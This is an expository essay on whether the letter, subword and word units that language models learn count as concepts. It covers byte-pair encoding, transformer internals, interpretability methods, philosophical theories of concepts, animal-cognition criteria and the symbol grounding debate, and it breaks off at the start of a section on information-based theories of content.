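# Whether the Character and Subword Units Learned by Language Models Count as Concepts

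## Characters, tokens and what a model learns about them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece, called a token. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Some tokens are single characters and many are whole words, but many others are fragments such as "est" or "ing", which are in the model's vocabulary only because they occur often. Inside trained models, researchers have found patterns that track letters, word parts, words, and the people and places that words name. They often call these patterns concepts. Whether the patterns deserve the label depends partly on where they come from, starting with the program that splits text into tokens before the model is trained.

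### Why models read tokens

A model that uses words as its units has no entry for any word outside its fixed list, and no list can include every name, compound, rare inflection and misspelling. Single characters avoid this problem, but according to *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026), they make sequences long, which requires more computation and obscures linguistic structure. The usual compromise is the subword, a token shorter than a word. Common words get their own token, and rare words are split into several subwords.

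Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026), in *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, ran the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 over 50,000 samples of educational web text and got an average of 4.75 bytes per token. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, so a subword model gets through more than four times as much text per step as a model that reads bytes or characters directly. Gigant and colleagues find that this extra throughput is one of the main reasons subword models perform better.

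### Byte-pair encoding by hand

Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, which began in 1994 as a data compression method. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to split words. The algorithm splits every word of a training corpus into characters, counts all pairs of neighbours, and joins the most frequent pair into a new unit, then repeats the counting and joining. The final vocabulary holds the starting characters plus one new entry per merge, and the number of merges is the only setting.

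Sennrich and colleagues illustrate byte-pair encoding with a corpus of four words: "low" (5 times), "lower" (2), "newest" (6) and "widest" (3). They also add a mark at the end of each word, which the counts here omit to keep the arithmetic simple. At the start, e+s and s+t each occur nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". The pair w+e occurs eight times, and l+o and o+w seven times each. The program breaks ties by choosing the pair it met first, so it merges e+s.

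| Merge | Pair joined | Count | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | l o w, l o w e r, n e w es t, w i d es t |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | l o w, l o w e r, n e w est, w i d est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo w, lo w e r, n e w est, w i d est |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low, low e r, n e w est, w i d est |

Recounting the pairs after the first merge changes the next merge. The count for w+e drops from eight to two, because the "e" that followed "w" in "newest" is now part of "es". A program that worked down the original list without recounting would have produced "we" instead.

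The word "lowest" is not in the corpus. The tokenizer splits it into letters, applies the merges in the order it learned them, and ends up with "low" and "est". These pieces match the adjective and the superlative ending, but the procedure doesn't use grammar or meaning. The same four merges split "nest" into "n" and "est". Three more merges, each joining a pair that occurs six times, would turn "newest" into a single token but leave "widest" as "w", "i", "d" and "est". The ending would then be a separate token in "widest" but not in "newest", only because "newest" is twice as frequent in the corpus.

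The same process produces real vocabularies on a much larger scale. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) lists 50,257 entries for OpenAI's GPT-2, 128,256 for Llama 3 and about 256,000 for Google's first Gemma models. Developers also sometimes change the tokenizer between versions of a product, so two successive versions can split the same sentence differently. *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's notice that Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, had a new tokenizer that could turn the same input into up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before.

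### One token's way through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) trained a small transformer, a version of the open-source model nanoGPT with 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer, and 768 numbers at each position in the text. Suppose a model of this size reads "the lowest" and its tokenizer has split the last word into "low" and "est".

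The tokenizer converts "est" to an index number, which the model uses to look up one row of a large table. That row of 768 numbers is the embedding of "est". It is the same wherever "est" occurs, whether in "lowest" or in "nest". The model then adds information about the token's position.

The numbers then pass through the layers, each of which has two steps. In the attention step, every head uses the numbers at each position to compute three shorter lists, called the query, key and value. For the position of "est", the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of each position up to and including its own. This means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The head divides these scores by the square root of the lists' length and converts them into weights that sum to one. It then averages the values using those weights and adds the result to the numbers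 already at that position. If a head gives "low" a large weight, information about "low" reaches the position of "est", and the subwords can begin to combine into a representation of the word.

The feed-forward step handles each position separately. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write it as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x + b_{in}) + b_{out}$$

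Here $x$ is the current list of 768 numbers. The matrix $W_{in}$ maps it to a longer list, the function $\sigma$ shrinks the negative entries, and $W_{out}$ maps the result back to 768 numbers. The entries of the longer list are the layer's neurons.

The list of numbers at a position after a given layer is a hidden state. Both steps add to it and neither overwrites it, so the hidden state after layer $\ell$ is

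$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

By the end of layer 12, the position of "est" holds its starting embedding plus 24 contributions. A last matrix converts this sum into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the model then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. In training by next-token prediction, the program compares those probabilities with the token that really came next and slightly adjusts all the model's numbers, including those in the embedding table. The training never supplies the fact that "est" is spelled with an "e", an "s" and a "t".

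### The entry, the embedding and what later layers add

People say "the token" for three different things, and arguments about concepts go wrong when they slide from one to another.

Each token has a vocabulary entry, which consists of a string and its index number. The tokenizer fixes this entry and, as *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) stresses, does so before the model sees any data. The model then learns an embedding for the entry. Patterns in later hidden states depend on both the token and the surrounding text.

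A model can have an entry in its vocabulary without having learned a useful embedding for it. GPT-2's vocabulary contains the entry "SolidGoldMagikarp", and GPT-J, a later open model by other developers, reuses GPT-2's tokenizer. Land and Bartolo searched both models for entries that had received very little training. They used the embeddings to pick out suspects, then gave the model repetitive prompts that would make it produce any normal token, and confirmed a suspect if its probability stayed under 1%. GPT-J failed this test on "SolidGoldMagikarp" but GPT-2 passed, although the entry is identical in the two models. The test confirmed 200 of 999 suspects in GPT-J and 67 of 999 in the largest GPT-2, probably because GPT-J's training text was less like the text used to build the tokenizer.

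Byte-pair encoding produces such leftovers by itself because it keeps the parts in its vocabulary after merging them. In the four-word corpus, "es" is useless after the second merge because every "es" is then part of an "est". A real example is GPT-2's "TheNitrome", a fragment of the longer entry "TheNitromeFan".

The token "bank" has the same embedding wherever it appears, but its later hidden states depend on context. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare the embedding to a definition without context, which might suggest a financial institution. If "water", "mud" and "fish" appear nearby, attention heads bring in information from those positions, and the hidden state comes to fit a riverbank. So an embedding can hold at most what is true of "bank" in general, and anything specific to one occurrence has to come from later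 layers.

### How researchers look inside

A hidden state of 768 numbers is a point in a space of 768 dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that responds to some property of the input, for example a direction along which tokens that begin with "s" score high. The score is the dot product of the hidden state with the direction. Occasionally a single neuron also responds to such a property. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 models that respond mainly to one letter and more weakly to tokens that begin with it. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use "feature" more strictly, for structures that also affect what the model does. The looser sense is safer to start from, because experiments have to determine whether the model uses a direction.

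To find features that nobody has thought to look for, researchers train a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a hidden state $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Its training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt hidden state and $z_i$ is the amount of feature $i$ in it. The first term penalises a poor copy, the second a copy that draws on too many features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is strongest and give it a name. The names can mislead. One example in Barez and colleagues is a "starts with S" feature that fails to respond to "short", because a separate feature for that one token has absorbed part of its direction.

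With a probe, by contrast, the researcher starts by choosing a property. In the standard setup, which Belinkov (2021) reviews in *Probing Classifiers*, the researcher trains a small classifier to predict that property from the model's internal numbers. Sato and Sasano, for instance, train one to predict from a token's embedding alone whether the token contains a given letter.

A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and gave some of them only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in these pairs, so it could not help with the task. Probes still told past from present in new sentences with 78 to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Models trained on the same amount of ordinary data scored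 only slightly better, at 80 to 83%. Much of the information came from pretrained word embeddings, since models that started from random embeddings reached only 60 to 63%. These were small sentence encoders of a pre-transformer design, but the same reasoning applies to any network, because a hidden state can contain information from an earlier step that no later step uses.

A probe that is too flexible may also pick up a property that merely goes along with the one of interest, or memorise its examples. Barez and colleagues recommend checking for this by training the same probe on random labels and seeing how much worse it does. A large gap means that the information is in the model's numbers, but not that the model uses it.

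To find out whether a model uses the information in a hidden state, researchers have to change that state. Activation patching does this by copying an internal value from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model completes "The opposite of hot is" with "cold". A researcher replaces the hidden state at "hot", in some middle layer, with the one recorded at "big" in "The opposite of big is". If the answer changes to "small", that hidden state carried the information the model needed to pick its answer.

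Ablation removes or neutralises part of a model, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average. Given the sequence A B C A B, certain attention heads find the earlier B and raise the probability of C. Removing these heads from a small attention-only model makes it worse at picking up patterns from its input, so the heads matter for that ability. Finding no effect is weaker evidence that a part is unimportant, because another part may perform the same function. Researchers can also ablate the direction that a probe relies on and see whether the model's behaviour changes, to test whether the model uses the information the probe detected.

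Researchers have used these tools to find units for letters, word parts and whole words, mostly in open models of modest size. The question is whether any of these units are concepts, and how they compare with people's categories for written forms and for the things that writing is about. A vocabulary entry alone seems a poor candidate, since GPT-J had one for "SolidGoldMagikarp" and could do almost nothing with it. The embeddings and the later features are harder to judge, and doing so requires a standard for what counts as a concept.

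## What makes a representation a concept

Philosophers and psychologists do not agree on what a concept is. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), psychologists tend to mean internal representations such as images or stereotypes, while logicians mean sets of real and possible objects. Philosophers of mind have also proposed rules of inference and abilities to tell things apart. The logicians' sense is little help here, because the set of words that begin with L exists whether or not any model has learned anything about it. The psychologists' sense is a better place to start because it concerns what goes on inside the model. It also fits the default position in cognitive science, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes as the view that concepts are mental representations that serve as the building blocks of thoughts.

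By convention, capital letters name a concept. DOG is the concept, "dog" is the English word, and dogs are the animals.

### What the main theories would require

Theories of concepts mostly deal with examples like DOG and FRUIT. Applying these theories to two simpler cases, the subword "ing" and a feature for "starts with L", helps show what they would require of a language model.

On the classical theory, a concept is a definition. BACHELOR consists of UNMARRIED and MAN, and someone falls under it if and only if he is both. "Starts with L" has an exact definition, unlike KNOWLEDGE, which philosophers have tried for decades to define. But the classical theory also requires the representation to be built from the parts of the definition. The model would need separate representations of the letter L and of first position, and its representation of "starts with L" would have to consist of them.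 For "ing", the parts would be three letters in order. The tokenizer assembles "ing" from smaller pieces, but the model's embedding for it has no marked parts. Experiments are needed to determine whether the embedding nevertheless represents the letters.

Definitions don't explain why some members of a category seem better examples than others. People judge apples more typical fruit than plums, and they are quicker to confirm that apples are fruit. Prototype theorists, who build on Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s, replace the definition with a set of common properties, and an item falls under the concept if it has enough of them. They would expect a unit for the ending "ing" to respond by degrees, perhaps strongly to "walking", less to "morning" and barely to "king". A unit that responds equally to all three is tracking a string of letters, and describing it with a prototype adds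 little.

Prototypes also don't fully explain how people categorise things. If a surgeon alters a dog to look like a raccoon, most people, including children, insist that it is still a dog. Nor can the prototype of a combined concept always be derived from the prototypes of its parts. People think of pet fish as brightly coloured, although neither pets nor fish typically are.

Exemplar theorists hold that a person remembers particular dogs and judges a new animal by its similarity to them, without storing a summary of the category. A model that worked this way would store familiar words such as "low", "lemon" and "light" and compare new words with them, so it would have no single representation of "starts with L". If researchers found one direction in a model's hidden states that gave every word starting with L a high score, and showed that the model relied on it, this would count against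 an exemplar account of that model.

The altered dog is easier to explain on psychologists' "theory theory", in which a concept gets its content from its role in a body of knowledge. Children have a rudimentary biology in which being a dog depends more on hidden properties than on looks. To count as a concept on this view, a unit that detects the letters "ing" would also need links to what the ending does, for instance that it attaches to verbs and that "walking" is to "walk" as "singing" is to "sing". "Starts with L" would need links to the alphabet and the order of a dictionary. But this view makes concepts hard to share, because two people with different beliefs about dogs would strictly have different DOG concepts, and so would two models trained on different text.

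The philosopher Jerry Fodor rejected all of these accounts. *Review Essay* (Stainton and Viger, 2000), which discusses Fodor's 1998 book, describes his alternative, atomism, on which having one concept never requires having any other. On this view, a representation is the concept DOG because of its relation to dogs. The idea has roots in Saul Kripke's work on names. If all you believe about Kurt Gödel is that he discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic, but he really stole the result from a man called Schmitt, you are still talking about Gödel when you use his name, and your belief about him is false.

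Atomism does not require a concept to have internal structure, so a single direction in a model's hidden states could qualify. But the direction would have to stand in the right relation to what it represents, and it is not obvious what relation a model trained only on text could have to a dog.

Other philosophers, including Michael Dummett, identify concepts with abilities. Having the concept CAT might amount to being able to tell cats from other things and draw some conclusions about them. On this view no internal unit is a concept, and researchers should study what the whole model can do, such as picking out the words on a list that start with L. In Daniel Dennett's example, it may make sense to describe a chess computer as thinking that it is good to get the queen out early, even though nothing in its program represents this. Similarly, a language model might handle first letters perfectly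 without any "starts with L" feature. Critics reply that the ability needs explaining, and that internal representations explain it best. With language models, researchers can at least look for those representations and intervene on them.

### What any theory has to deliver

Before arguing for atomism, Fodor listed five conditions that he thought any acceptable theory of concepts had to meet. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, describe the ones they use as fairly uncontroversial. The five are:

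1. Concepts are mental particulars, which function as "mental causes and effects".
2. Concepts are categories. They apply to things in the world, and those things fall under them.
3. Concepts are compositional. They are constituents of thoughts and of one another, and a complex representation inherits its content from its constituents.
4. Quite a lot of concepts are learned.
5. Concepts are public, meaning that different people can have the same one.

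The third condition is meant to explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor's explanation is that both thoughts use the same parts. The fourth condition doesn't help decide which units in a language model are concepts, since the model learned all its embeddings and features in training. The fifth allows psychology, as a science, to generalise across people. If everybody's concept WATER were different, Fodor argued, the generalisation that thirsty people seek water would apply to one person at most.

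Gareth Evans proposed a related requirement in 1982, known as the generality constraint. *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (2011) quotes him as saying that if a person can think that *a* is *F*, that person must have "the conceptual resources for entertaining the thought that *a* is *G*", for every property *G* of which the person has a conception. Philosophers usually add that the person must also be able to think that *b* is *F*, that *c* is *F*, and so on. The constraint covers thoughts that one can entertain, whether or not they are true. So a system that can represent "lemon" as starting with L, and that also has a conception of ending with T, should be able to represent "lemon" as ending with T and reject that as false.

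Philosophers disagree about how far this generality has to extend. *The generality of particular thought* objects to two arguments for the strong constraint and defends a weaker one. The difference matters for language models because a unit that recombines in some tasks but not others fails the strong constraint but might still satisfy a weaker one.

### Criteria for animals

Researchers who study animals cannot ask their subjects what they think, so they have had to find behavioural criteria for concepts. Language models pose a similar problem. In 1976, Richard Herrnstein and colleagues trained pigeons to peck according to whether a photograph showed a tree. The birds responded correctly to distant trees and parts of trees, and they did not mistake celery or a vine climbing a wall for a tree. Many scientists cited this as proof that pigeons have concepts, an early example of the main pitfall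 in this kind of research.

In *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, Allen and Hauser (1991) think it goes too far to conclude that an animal has a concept of X because it can pick out Xs. You could teach someone to pick the distributors out of a pile of car engine parts by their shape, and they might still have no idea what a distributor is. Allen and Hauser distinguish recognising an X from recognising something *as* an X, which requires a representation of X that is separate from the perceptual cues for it.

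Ants can sort the dead from the living very reliably without having a concept of death. Workers of the species *Pogonomyrmex barbatus* carry dead nestmates to a refuse pile, and the biologist E. O. Wilson reported that they do the same with almost any object daubed with oleic acid, including living nestmates. In an ordinary nest, the acid is generally present on dead ants but not on living ones, so the workers can sort them by responding to the acid alone.

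Allen and Hauser instead propose looking for two abilities. The animal should be able to take information from a variety of perceptual inputs and use it in a range of situations, and it should be able to change what it treats as evidence. People did the second when they learned to resuscitate and stopped treating a missing pulse as proof of death. Allen and Hauser suggest playing a vervet monkey the recorded distress call of her dead infant. If she saw the infant die and soon stops responding to the call, that is some evidence that she has used one kind of information to change her response to another. They admit that a lack of response is hard to interpret, since she may not have heard the call.

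The ant example is a warning for anyone who names features in a language model. A feature labelled "starts with L" may respond only to a memorised list of tokens. It would look right on ordinary text, and researchers could find out only by presenting the same words in an unusual form, such as "lemon" split into single letters.

Later proposals make the demand more specific. Colin Allen's *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999) adds that the animal should be able to detect some of its own mistakes in telling Xs from other things, and learn to do better as a result. Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels, in *Animal minds and the possession of concepts* (2007), require that the animal can represent a property as one value on a dimension, such as green as a colour. Their main example is Alex, a grey parrot trained by Irene Pepperberg. Shown a green, round object, Alex could correctly name its colour or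 its shape, depending on the question, so his answer depended on more than what he saw. Equivalently, a language model would represent "starts with L" and "starts with M" as alternatives in a system of first letters, and would use that system when a question is about first letters and ignore it when the question is about length.

Quilty-Dunn rejects such criteria, arguing that a representation need not be independent of the current stimulus to be a concept. In his view, concepts are representations of a certain sort and in principle require no particular abilities. Paternoster, by contrast, requires abstraction, directedness, multimodality and off-line processing. If multimodality means drawing on more than one sense, a model trained only on text cannot meet that requirement, however good its units are.

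### Fodor's conditions as experiments

Lovering and Pavlick turned Fodor's list into tests for neural networks. They merged conditions 2 and 5, split condition 3 into two tests and left out condition 4. They tested five image models and no language models. Three of the image models were pretrained on large image collections, and two started from random weights.

The images were artificial and belonged to 18 invented classes with names like "dax" and "blick", with 1,000 training examples of each. Every class combined one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and a clean or fuzzy outline. A "dax" had ovals with clean outlines in a horizontal layout, so DAX is a composite concept with HORIZONTAL as one of its parts. Lovering and Pavlick used linear probes to read a part out of a network, and removed it by deleting the direction that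 best separates its possible values.

The test of grounding changed one property of an image, kept everything else fixed, and checked whether the predicted class changed as it should. The networks were correct about 98% of the time. They did worse after training on images in which each class nearly always had its own colour. When 99% of the training images followed that pattern, the pretrained networks correctly classified 75% of new images that broke it, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

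The next test was whether VERTICAL has the same representation whatever shape it occurs with. Probes trained on each layout with only one combination of shape and outline recognised it in other combinations about 75% of the time, and training on more varied examples raised their accuracy. The modularity test then checked whether shape and outline could still be read from the representation after the layout was removed, and they mostly could.

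All five networks failed the causal test. Once the layout is removed, a network should be unable to distinguish two classes that differ only in layout, but these networks still distinguished them far more often than chance. Repeating the removal didn't fix this, because it also damaged the other properties.

This failure is hard to interpret. The network may represent OVAL and HORIZONTAL but also have a separate representation for the combination and use only that to pick the label. (A language model might likewise represent "lowest" both as "low" plus "est" and as one word.) Or the removal may have been incomplete, since it took out a single direction, only at the network's output, and could not remove information encoded nonlinearly. Lovering and Pavlick also looked at successive layers and found that the parts became readable before the combination did, as they would if the network built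 the combination from the parts. But until the last layer, the probes and the classifier mostly made mistakes on different images. That is inconclusive too, since two classifiers that are both guessing would also disagree. The test's result depends on both the network and the tool used to intervene on it, so the failure may well reflect the limits of the tool used in 2022.

### Features as concepts

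Beckmann and Queloz are more optimistic, based on evidence from language models. They argue that features are functionally analogous to human concepts in the respects that matter, because a feature connects the different ways one thing can appear. Next-token prediction encourages models to learn these connections, though a model will never learn a distinction that doesn't improve its predictions. For example, text about the Golden Gate Bridge may call it San Francisco's most famous landmark or describe its colour, in any of hundreds of languages, and a model predicts better if it treats all of these as being about the same bridge.

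Beckmann and Queloz take their main example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, from work by Anthropic researchers on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. They judge the feature by three criteria. The first is sensitivity, meaning that the feature responds reliably to references to the bridge, in several languages and in pictures. A feature for bridges in general would do that too, so the second is specificity. The strongest responses occurred only when the Golden Gate Bridge was present, although similar bridges could produce weaker ones. The third is causal effect. When the researchers amplified the feature, which they call steering, the model kept returning to the bridge, even naming it when a user asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

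This is much better evidence than a successful probe. But a feature that can dominate a conversation at an unnatural strength may have a more modest effect at its normal strength, so the steering result leaves its usual role uncertain. A useful further test would be to switch the feature off and ask the model ordinary questions about San Francisco. Beckmann and Queloz also acknowledge a continuing debate over whether sparse autoencoders, the source of such features, find the model's own units or sometimes produce statistical artefacts.

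Their larger reservation is that a model can have several mechanisms working on the same task at once, which they call parallel mechanisms. They think this makes its understanding radically different from a person's, even where a feature functions as a concept. So finding a good "starts with L" feature would not show that the model always uses it to answer questions about first letters.

### Looser uses of the word

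In machine learning, "concept" often means much less. In the textbook theory of concept learning, a concept is simply a subset of the possible inputs. Interpretability researchers often use the word for any property for which they have labelled examples, and the computer scientist Omid Madani uses it for strings of characters that his systems have learned. In statistical models of text, a concept may be a latent variable, which is a hidden quantity that the researcher assumes to have influenced the words. If $c$ is the hidden topic of a text $x$, the model is

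$$p(x) = \sum_c p(c)\,p(x \mid c)$$

The variable $c$ is included because it helps fit the text. A language model trained on that text may have no internal state that corresponds to $c$. These technical uses of "concept" are reasonable, but finding concepts in these senses does not by itself show that a model has concepts in the psychologists' sense.

### Five tests

The conditions above overlap enough to give five tests that researchers can apply to a unit in a language model. The table shows what each test would mean for "starts with L".

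| Test | Question about the unit | Example of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Unification of varied inputs | Does it treat alike inputs that look different but share the property, and leave out the rest? | It responds to "lemon", "LEMON" and a spelled-out "l-e-m-o-n", but not to "melon" |
| Stability across contexts and learners | Is it the same representation in new surroundings, and do other models learn it? | One probe works on word lists, poems and code, and a separately trained model has a counterpart |
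| Causal role in behaviour | Does changing it change behaviour in the way the property predicts? | Removing it spoils answers about first letters and little else |
| Recombination | Can it combine with other representations and leave them intact? | The model can name an animal that starts with L |
| Being about something | Is there something it applies to, so that applying it can be a mistake? | Applying it to "melon" would be an error about that word |

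The unification test draws on the animal research and on Beckmann and Queloz's criteria of sensitivity and specificity. A definitional theorist would want unification to be exact, while a prototype theorist would expect borderline cases. An exemplar theorist would reject it as a test of single units, because on that view the system unifies items by comparing each new one with many stored ones.

Stability requires that a representation survive a change of context and that other learners share it. Lovering and Pavlick use the first requirement to test VERTICAL, and the second is Fodor's fifth condition. Theory theorists have reason to drop the second requirement, or to require only that learners' concepts be similar rather than identical.

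The causal test applies Fodor's first condition. Someone who thinks concepts are abilities would say the test explains a concept without identifying one. Quilty-Dunn could treat any effect on behaviour that the test requires as at most evidence of a concept, since he thinks no ability is part of what a concept is. Lovering and Pavlick found this test the hardest to run well.

The requirement that concepts recombine follows from Fodor's third condition and from Evans. It should carry less weight for anyone who takes the pet fish example to show that real concepts don't combine neatly. The requirement that a concept be about something is Fodor's second condition. An atomist treats it as decisive and the other four requirements as only signs that a representation is a concept. Error correction of the kind Allen looks for in animals would be good evidence that a representation is about something.

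Some philosophers would object to using a single list of tests. Edouard Machery thinks that prototypes, theories and the other proposed structures have too little in common to form one kind of thing, and that psychologists should give up the notion of a concept. Pluralists answer that a concept can have several kinds of structure, such as a prototype for quick judgements and a theory for considered ones. If Machery is right, the five tests are still worth running because each checks for an interesting property, but passing all five would not make a unit a concept.

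### Concepts of writing and concepts of things

LETTER L is a concept of a piece of writing and applies to marks on paper or characters in a file, whereas DOG is a concept of animals. We use "form concepts" for concepts like LETTER L, and "meaning concepts" for concepts like DOG, which are about what writing stands for.

Form concepts are as much concepts as any others. A person who has the concept LETTER L recognises the letter in print and in bad handwriting, as a capital and in lower case. They can also place it in the alphabet, look for it at the end of a word, and be wrong about whether a scribble is an L. "Starts with L" is a composite form concept made up of LETTER L and a position.

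Letters are part of the text a language model is trained on, but the tokenizer replaces groups of them with index numbers before the model receives them. The model learns about dogs only from text, though from an enormous amount of it, and philosophers disagree about whether that is enough for it to have the concept of a dog.

A unit's pattern of responses can reveal which kind of concept it might be, even though its label doesn't. Suppose a feature responds to "dog". If it also responds to "dogma" and "dogged", it is probably tracking the letters. If it responds to "hound" and to the German "Hund", it is tracking something closer to the animal. A unit labeled "ing" could represent more things. A unit for the string should respond to both "king" and "walking", while a unit for the English verb ending should respond only to "walking". A unit for actions in progress should also respond to the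 French phrase "en train de marcher", which doesn't contain "ing".

### Why it may be a matter of degree

A unit can pass these tests to different extents. It may unify nearly all spellings of a word or only the common ones, and it may recombine freely in English but hardly at all in computer code. Researchers who set a threshold have to choose where to put it. Lovering and Pavlick counted accuracy above 75% as high in two of their tests and called that figure arbitrary.

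The philosopher Nicholas Shea draws the same lesson for concepts in general. His book *Concepts at the Interface* describes how people use concepts to draw on many stores of information and to simulate situations with special-purpose systems, such as those for perception and movement. This happens in working memory, guided by attention and self-monitoring. In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, a reply to critics, Shea considers whether a language model that lacks much of this machinery could have concepts. He treats "concept" as a theoretical term with more than one possible definition. A rich definition would require all of these attributes, while a narrow one might require only the capacity for general-purpose combination, and could then include young children, computational systems and perhaps some animals. He thinks there may turn out to be a sharp natural boundary, but real systems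 may also just have more or fewer of these attributes. He recommends being clear about which attributes are in question and what they explain.

An atomist can reject part of this by arguing that a representation either is about dogs or isn't, and that how well the system uses it is a separate matter. But evidence about what a unit represents comes from how the unit behaves, and that evidence comes in degrees. Whether a model has concepts also depends on the definition. Under Shea's narrow definition, a language model would have concepts if its units for letters and words combined freely enough. Under his rich definition, the chatbots he discusses would have none, however well their individual features scored.

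## What a unit learned from text can be about

Some philosophers and linguists think that a model trained only on text must fail the last of the five tests, however well it does on the others. Put in terms of concepts, their argument has three premises:

1. A concept has to be about something.
2. To be about something in the world, a representation needs a link to it other than through text.
3. A model trained only on text has no such link.

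If all three are true, no unit in such a model is a concept of a dog, or of anything else outside the text.

The requirement that concepts be about something comes from Fodor, and the demand for a link beyond text comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who described the "symbol grounding problem" in 1990. Harnad thought that programs that only manipulate symbols are like someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where each word leads to more words and the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. He thought the programs' symbols need connections to sensory representations.

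Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply this reasoning to language models. They define meaning as a relation between linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate, and conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn it. They are discussing whether models understand language, but Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that the same worry arises about what a model's internal states represent.

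Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It can manage small talk. But when the other castaway describes her new coconut catapult, it can only send a vague, friendly reply, and when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't give her any useful advice. GPT-2 generated "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

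The prediction that the octopus would fail questions like the one about the catapult has not held up well. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) pointed out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that models often gave plausible answers to such questions, and they changed the story so that the castaways might never notice the switch. A sceptic can still insist that nothing in the octopus is about coconuts, but can no longer cite the octopus's mistakes as evidence.

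Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the published views into five positions and adds a sixth. The sorting depends on a distinction between inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text (buying a car implies buying a vehicle), and referential semantics, which concerns relations between words and the world.

| Position | Inferential semantics | Referential semantics |
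|---|---|---|
| All syntax | No | No |
| Inference only | Yes | No |
| Reference through structure | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal structure mirrors the world's |
| Reference through chains of use | Yes | Yes, because the model's words descend from people's use of them |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only after training on human feedback |
| Søgaard's own | Yes | Yes, for both internal and external reasons |

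Søgaard suspects that people who say models learn only syntax would, if pressed, accept that they also learn inference, since models are clearly good at synonyms and entailment. The real dispute is then whether models learn reference. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who credit models with inference only, think reference matters less than people suppose, because "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" have meaning but no clear referent.

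This is an objection to the premise that a concept has to be about something, and it has its own problems. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, note that if a concept's meaning depends on its place in a whole network, a change anywhere could change every meaning. The philosopher Ned Block, who developed the view, also required the network to connect perception with behaviour. Because dogs exist, a representation unconnected to them would be a strange candidate for the concept DOG.

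### Whether the link has to bypass text

Harnad's remedy is weaker than it looks. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. A representation of dogs might be linked to dogs, to a mental image of a dog, to other representations such as PET and FURRY, to another speaker's use of the word, or to a store of facts about dogs. Only the link to dogs leads out of the circle. A mental image is another representation, so something has to make it about dogs too.

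To illustrate this, they imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would connect the word "dog" with sights, sounds and movements. But like a language model, it would have only data produced by other beings' encounters with the world.

People also refer to many things they know only through words. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) gives Napoleon and electrons as examples. On Kripke's view of names, a speaker can refer to Napoleon because a chain of earlier speakers leads back to him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's training text consists of words with histories of this kind, so the model's words can refer too. But Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name as others had, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything.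 Steffen Koch thinks a design that reproduces existing patterns of use can take the place of that intention.

Søgaard finds this too permissive, because a model that had learned only that full stops often come before capital letters would still stand at the end of the right chain. A further difficulty for the question of concepts is that the chain explains why a word on the screen refers to dogs, but not what goes on inside the model. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, compare this to someone reading French sentences aloud phonetically without knowing French. Knowing whether the sentences mean anything when that person says them wouldn't tell us what the person thinks. Rhee accepts the chains but adds that they do not explain how a model uses what it has inherited, for instance to tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas.

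### Information

Philosophers have several theories of content, which try to explain what makes a representation about one thing rather than another. Goldstein and Levinstein test language models against the main theories and argue that models can satisfy them all.

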